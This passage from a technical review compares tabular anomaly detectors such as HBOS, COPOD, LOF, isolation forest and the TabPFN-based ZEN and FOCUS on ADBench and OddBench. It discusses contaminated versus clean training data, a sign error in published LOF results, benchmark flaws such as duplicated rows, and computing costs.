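COPOD's result shows that an additive score isn't automatically robust to noise. COPOD adds a term for every column, so once the noise columns are included, 50 of its 56 terms are random, and together they can outweigh the six useful ones. An analyst who uses HBOS, ECOD or COPOD should therefore choose the columns carefully, whereas DIAD can do some of this selection itself, at least when the noise is uniform.

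### A baseline with its sign reversed

The LOF column of the 2023 comparison looks wrong. LOF, which compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours, has a mean AUC of only 40.2%. On Vowels its AUC is 5.7%, so reversing its ranking would make it an accurate detector, with an AUC of 94.3%.

That is exactly the figure that Gopalan and colleagues reported for LOF on Vowels. On each of the 12 datasets the two papers share, their LOF figures add up to 100%, as they do for Thyroid and Mammography with added noise. The obvious explanation is that Chang and colleagues used a version of LOF that gives higher scores to normal records and forgot to change the sign. They left LOF out of one average because most of its figures were below 50%.

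Correcting the sign on all 18 datasets raises LOF's mean AUC to 59.8%, which is still the lowest of the eleven detectors. LOF then beats DIAD on Vowels, NYC and smtp, so DIAD's mean rank worsens from 3.6 to about 3.8, but no other detector overtakes it. The correction matters more for the noise test, because LOF got 16.8 points worse when the researchers added noise, not 16.8 points better as the published figures imply. The error doesn't affect any other detector's AUC.

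### Contaminated training data in 2026

More recent comparisons mostly use ADBench, and they confirm that simple additive scores are competitive when the training data may contain anomalies. Diop ran 17 detectors on ADBench's 47 tabular datasets, fitting each detector to the same unlabelled records it then scored. Diop's own detector, WAND, had the highest average at 77.7%, followed by isolation forest at 76.2%, PIDForest at 75.0%, COPOD at 74.8%, ECOD at 74.4% and HBOS at 74.3%. The differences in rank among these six detectors were not statistically significant. The averages don't all cover the same datasets, because some detectors exceeded a five-minute limit on the largest tables.

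Diop also trained three older neural networks on 16 of the datasets: an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which learns a distribution over its compressed codes) and DeepSVDD. They averaged 79.0%, 82.1% and 79.8%, all below isolation forest's 85.4%.

Detectors based on pretrained transformers have since become clearly more accurate than additive models. *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) presents two detectors based on TabPFN, which was pretrained for prediction rather than anomaly detection. The simpler one, ZEN, feeds each record through TabPFN and takes the outputs of the last four of its 24 layers. It then measures the record's average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours in that representation. ZEN does this with five random halves of the features and once with all of them, then combines the results.

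ZEN also reduces the influence of anomalies hidden in the training data. It gives every training record a trust weight, which is low if the record is far from its own neighbours, and divides distances to that record by the weight. Suppose a fraudulent payment is 1 unit away from an earlier fraud that nobody caught. If the earlier fraud has a weight of 0.7, the distance becomes 1.43, so the new payment looks less normal. An ordinary training record with a weight of 1.16 would reduce the same distance to 0.86. (The two weights are the averages that Bershtman and Cohen measured for anomalous and normal training records.)

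The second detector, FOCUS, adjusts TabPFN's weights over two passes through the training data to move trusted records closer to a common centre. It then scores records as ZEN does.

Bershtman and Cohen tested 18 detectors on the 47 datasets, with contaminated and with clean training data. These are the mean AUCs for nine of them:

| Detector | Contaminated | Clean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
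| FOCUS | 80.0% | 85.9% | 5.9 |
| ZEN | 79.7% | 85.2% | 5.5 |
| Isolation forest | 76.4% | 79.6% | 3.2 |
| HBOS | 74.4% | 77.4% | 3.0 |
| COPOD | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.1 |
| ECOD | 73.9% | 74.2% | 0.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.9% | 85.1% | 11.2 |
| DeepSVDD | 70.9% | 74.7% | 3.8 |
| LOF | 65.4% | 82.9% | 17.5 |

With contaminated data, FOCUS beats the best additive scores by 5.6 points and isolation forest by 3.6, and its leads over isolation forest and each additive score are statistically significant. The pretrained network accounts for only part of the improvement. Distances in TabPFN's representation alone gave 74.1%, barely more than the 73.9% for distances between the raw records. The trust weights produced the largest single improvement, 2.8 points. Other neighbour-based detectors could in principle use the same idea.

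None of these comparisons includes DIAD. If its 1.3-point lead over isolation forest on the 18 datasets carried over to ADBench, it would score about 77.7%, between isolation forest and ZEN. This is a rough guess because DIAD's lead depends heavily on two datasets.

### Clean training data in 2026

Most additive scores fall further behind when every training record is normal. HBOS is 8.5 points behind FOCUS in the table above, and ECOD and COPOD are more than 11 behind. But nearest neighbours comes closest to the two TabPFN-based detectors. It is 0.8 points behind FOCUS and has a better average rank. An analyst with clean data can therefore use a checkable detector while losing very little accuracy, as long as a list of similar records is a sufficient explanation. That list doesn't include a breakdown by feature or a plot of what counts as normal.

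Ding and colleagues tested OutFormer with clean data on ADBench's full 57 datasets, ten of which are not ordinary tables but features that neural networks extracted from images and text. These are the average ranks of seven of the 12 detectors, with the last column covering ADBench and two new collections, more than 1,500 datasets in all:

| Detector | ADBench | All collections |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.0 | 5.1 |
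| TabPFN-OD | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| SCAD | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| LOF | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Isolation forest | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| DeepSVDD | 9.8 | 6.3 |

TabPFN-OD uses TabPFN to predict each feature from the others, and its anomaly score is the average prediction error. The paper calls OutFormer's lead over all the other detectors on ADBench significant, but its test gives p-values of 0.12 against TabPFN-OD and 0.06 against nearest neighbours, both above its threshold of 0.05. On the larger collection, OutFormer ties with both on AUC and has a clear lead only on the area under the precision-recall curve. DeepSVDD trails nearest neighbours in both columns. The tables don't include HBOS, ECOD, COPOD or DIAD, so they don't measure how far additive scores are from OutFormer in accuracy.

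High accuracy on clean data may not require a trained network. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, pass each record through one layer with fixed random weights. They then measure its Mahalanobis distance from the normal records, which is the distance from their average, adjusted for how the features vary together. The mean AUC on the 47 ADBench tables was 86.4%, about the same as FOCUS achieved in a separate test.

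Without the random layer, the square of this distance would be a GA²M with one parabola per feature and one heatmap per pair of features, for the same reason that the squared invoice discrepancy in the previous section is one. The random layer makes the score opaque by mixing all the features and transforming the result nonlinearly.

### Why the two kinds of result cannot be merged

Comparing figures from clean and contaminated tests can mislead. Nearest neighbours scores 85.1% with clean training data, 10.7 points above HBOS's 74.4% with contaminated data. When both detectors use the same kind of training data, nearest neighbours leads by 7.7 points if it is clean and trails by 0.5 if it is contaminated. LOF ranks last of the 18 detectors with contaminated data but fourth with clean data. SCAD ranks below isolation forest in the 2023 comparison and well above it in the OutFormer tests, although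 those tests also used different datasets.

Contamination hurts neighbour-based detectors most because one hidden anomaly in the training data can make a similar test record look normal. Histograms and tail shares change much less. If 2% of the training payments are fraudulent, they add at most 2% of the data to any histogram bar, although this can still matter if the bar would otherwise be empty.

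The test records differ too. For a table of 10,000 records, 500 of them anomalous, Bershtman and Cohen's contaminated test set contains 30% of each class, or 2,850 normal records and 150 anomalies. Their clean test set also has 2,850 normal records but includes all 500 anomalies, which raises the share of anomalies from 5% to about 15%. This doesn't systematically change the AUC, but it triples the area under the precision-recall curve expected from random guessing.

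ADBench's official program also enlarges tables with fewer than 1,000 records by duplicating rows before it splits the data into training and test records. Bershtman and Cohen found that most test records in the 12 affected datasets have an exact copy in the training data, and they corrected the error for their own tests. In a clean test, such copies would favour nearest neighbours, since many normal test records would be at distance zero from a training record.

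### Larger benchmarks and their critics

ADBench may also be too easy for detectors that measure overall distance. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MACRODATA* that most of its anomalies resemble strong random noise in all the features at once. Their indirect evidence is that three of the best detectors on ADBench rely on this idea of an anomaly. These are nearest neighbours, a diffusion-based method that gives the same ranking as the average squared distance to the nearest neighbours, and a transformer pretrained on outliers with inflated variance. If the argument is right, ADBench barely tests for anomalies that involve a specific combination of three features, and a good result there is no evidence that a GA²M can do without three-feature terms.

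They also object that nearly half the datasets have fewer than 20 features and that some are near-duplicates of others, such as Satellite and Satimage-2. Another pair they cite, BreastW and Mammography, is a mistaken example, because BreastW has nine features and 683 records, while Mammography has six features and over 11,000 records. Most detectors exceed 90% on some easy datasets and are close to guessing on some hard ones. Diop found that every detector ranked the anomalies in Vertebral worse than chance.

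The replacement, MacrOData, has 2,446 datasets. The most relevant part here is OddBench, which has 790 real tables whose descriptions mention problems such as fraud, failures or defects. The rest are 800 artificial tables and 856 tables where the researchers treated one class as normal and the others as outliers. The official training sets contain only normal records, but a researcher can combine them with the test sets to study contaminated data.

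In *When Identical Rows Disagree*, Deng (2026) trained four detectors on the normal records of OddBench's 690 public datasets. Isolation forest had a mean AUC of 71.2%, HBOS 67.3%, ECOD 66.5% and COPOD 65.4%. All four scored lower than on the older ADBench with clean data, so anomalies that matter to someone seem harder to find than those in ADBench. HBOS trails isolation forest by 3.9 points on OddBench and 2.2 on ADBench, while the gaps for ECOD and COPOD are similar on both benchmarks.

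Deng also found problems with OddBench itself. In 355 of the 690 datasets, some test rows also occur in the training data. In 137, at least one test anomaly is identical to a training record labelled as normal. No detector can separate records with identical features but different labels, and on 17 datasets this alone keeps the highest possible AUC below 95%.

Repeated rows can also change which detector looks best. When Deng recalculated the AUCs, counting each distinct row once per label, the best of the four detectors changed on 30 datasets. The repetition could be real, such as 500 customers making the same purchase, or an error from merging tables. HBOS and DIAD count rows, so they treat a frequently repeated row as very normal in either case. Deng's comparison does not include DIAD.

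### Training, tuning and explanation costs

Additive scores based on counting are the fastest to compute. HBOS, for example, takes well under a minute for a million records. PIDForest is slower to train, but Gopalan and colleagues needed about five minutes on a laptop for their largest dataset, of over half a million records. WAND scored all 47 ADBench datasets in 1.7 minutes on one processor.

Chang and colleagues don't report DIAD's running time. Its default settings imply that it processes 2,000 batches of 2,048 records, or about 4.1 million records, regardless of the size of the table. Training should therefore take a similar time on Donors and Vowels if they have similar numbers of features, even though it makes fewer than seven passes over Donors and about 2,800 over Vowels. DIAD uses a graphics processor, whose memory limited the size of the attention part of the network.

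OutFormer's developers did most of the computing in advance, training a network with 45 million parameters on 1.5 million artificial datasets using four graphics processors. Users don't have to train anything, but the network scores each new table 50 times with different samples of records and features, and averages the results.

ZEN and FOCUS process about 3,500 records per minute on an A100, an expensive graphics processor, so a million payments would take almost five hours. Bershtman and Cohen say that fewer repetitions would reduce that time considerably, in some cases with no measurable loss of accuracy. They have not tested either detector with more than 10,000 training records.

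Without labels, any detector is hard to tune, whether or not it is interpretable. Diop estimated how much tuning could help by using the test labels to choose the best value of one WAND setting for each dataset. The mean AUC rose from 77.7% to 80.0%, a larger gain than the difference between isolation forest and any of the additive scores in that comparison. Tuning this way requires labels, but the result suggests that an analyst who can label some records may gain more from doing so than from switching detectors.

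Additive detectors save the most time on explanations, because computing the score also produces its breakdown. If SHAP needed as many queries per record for ZEN as it did for WAND, each explanation would take nearly three minutes, and explaining 100 alarms would take over four and a half hours.
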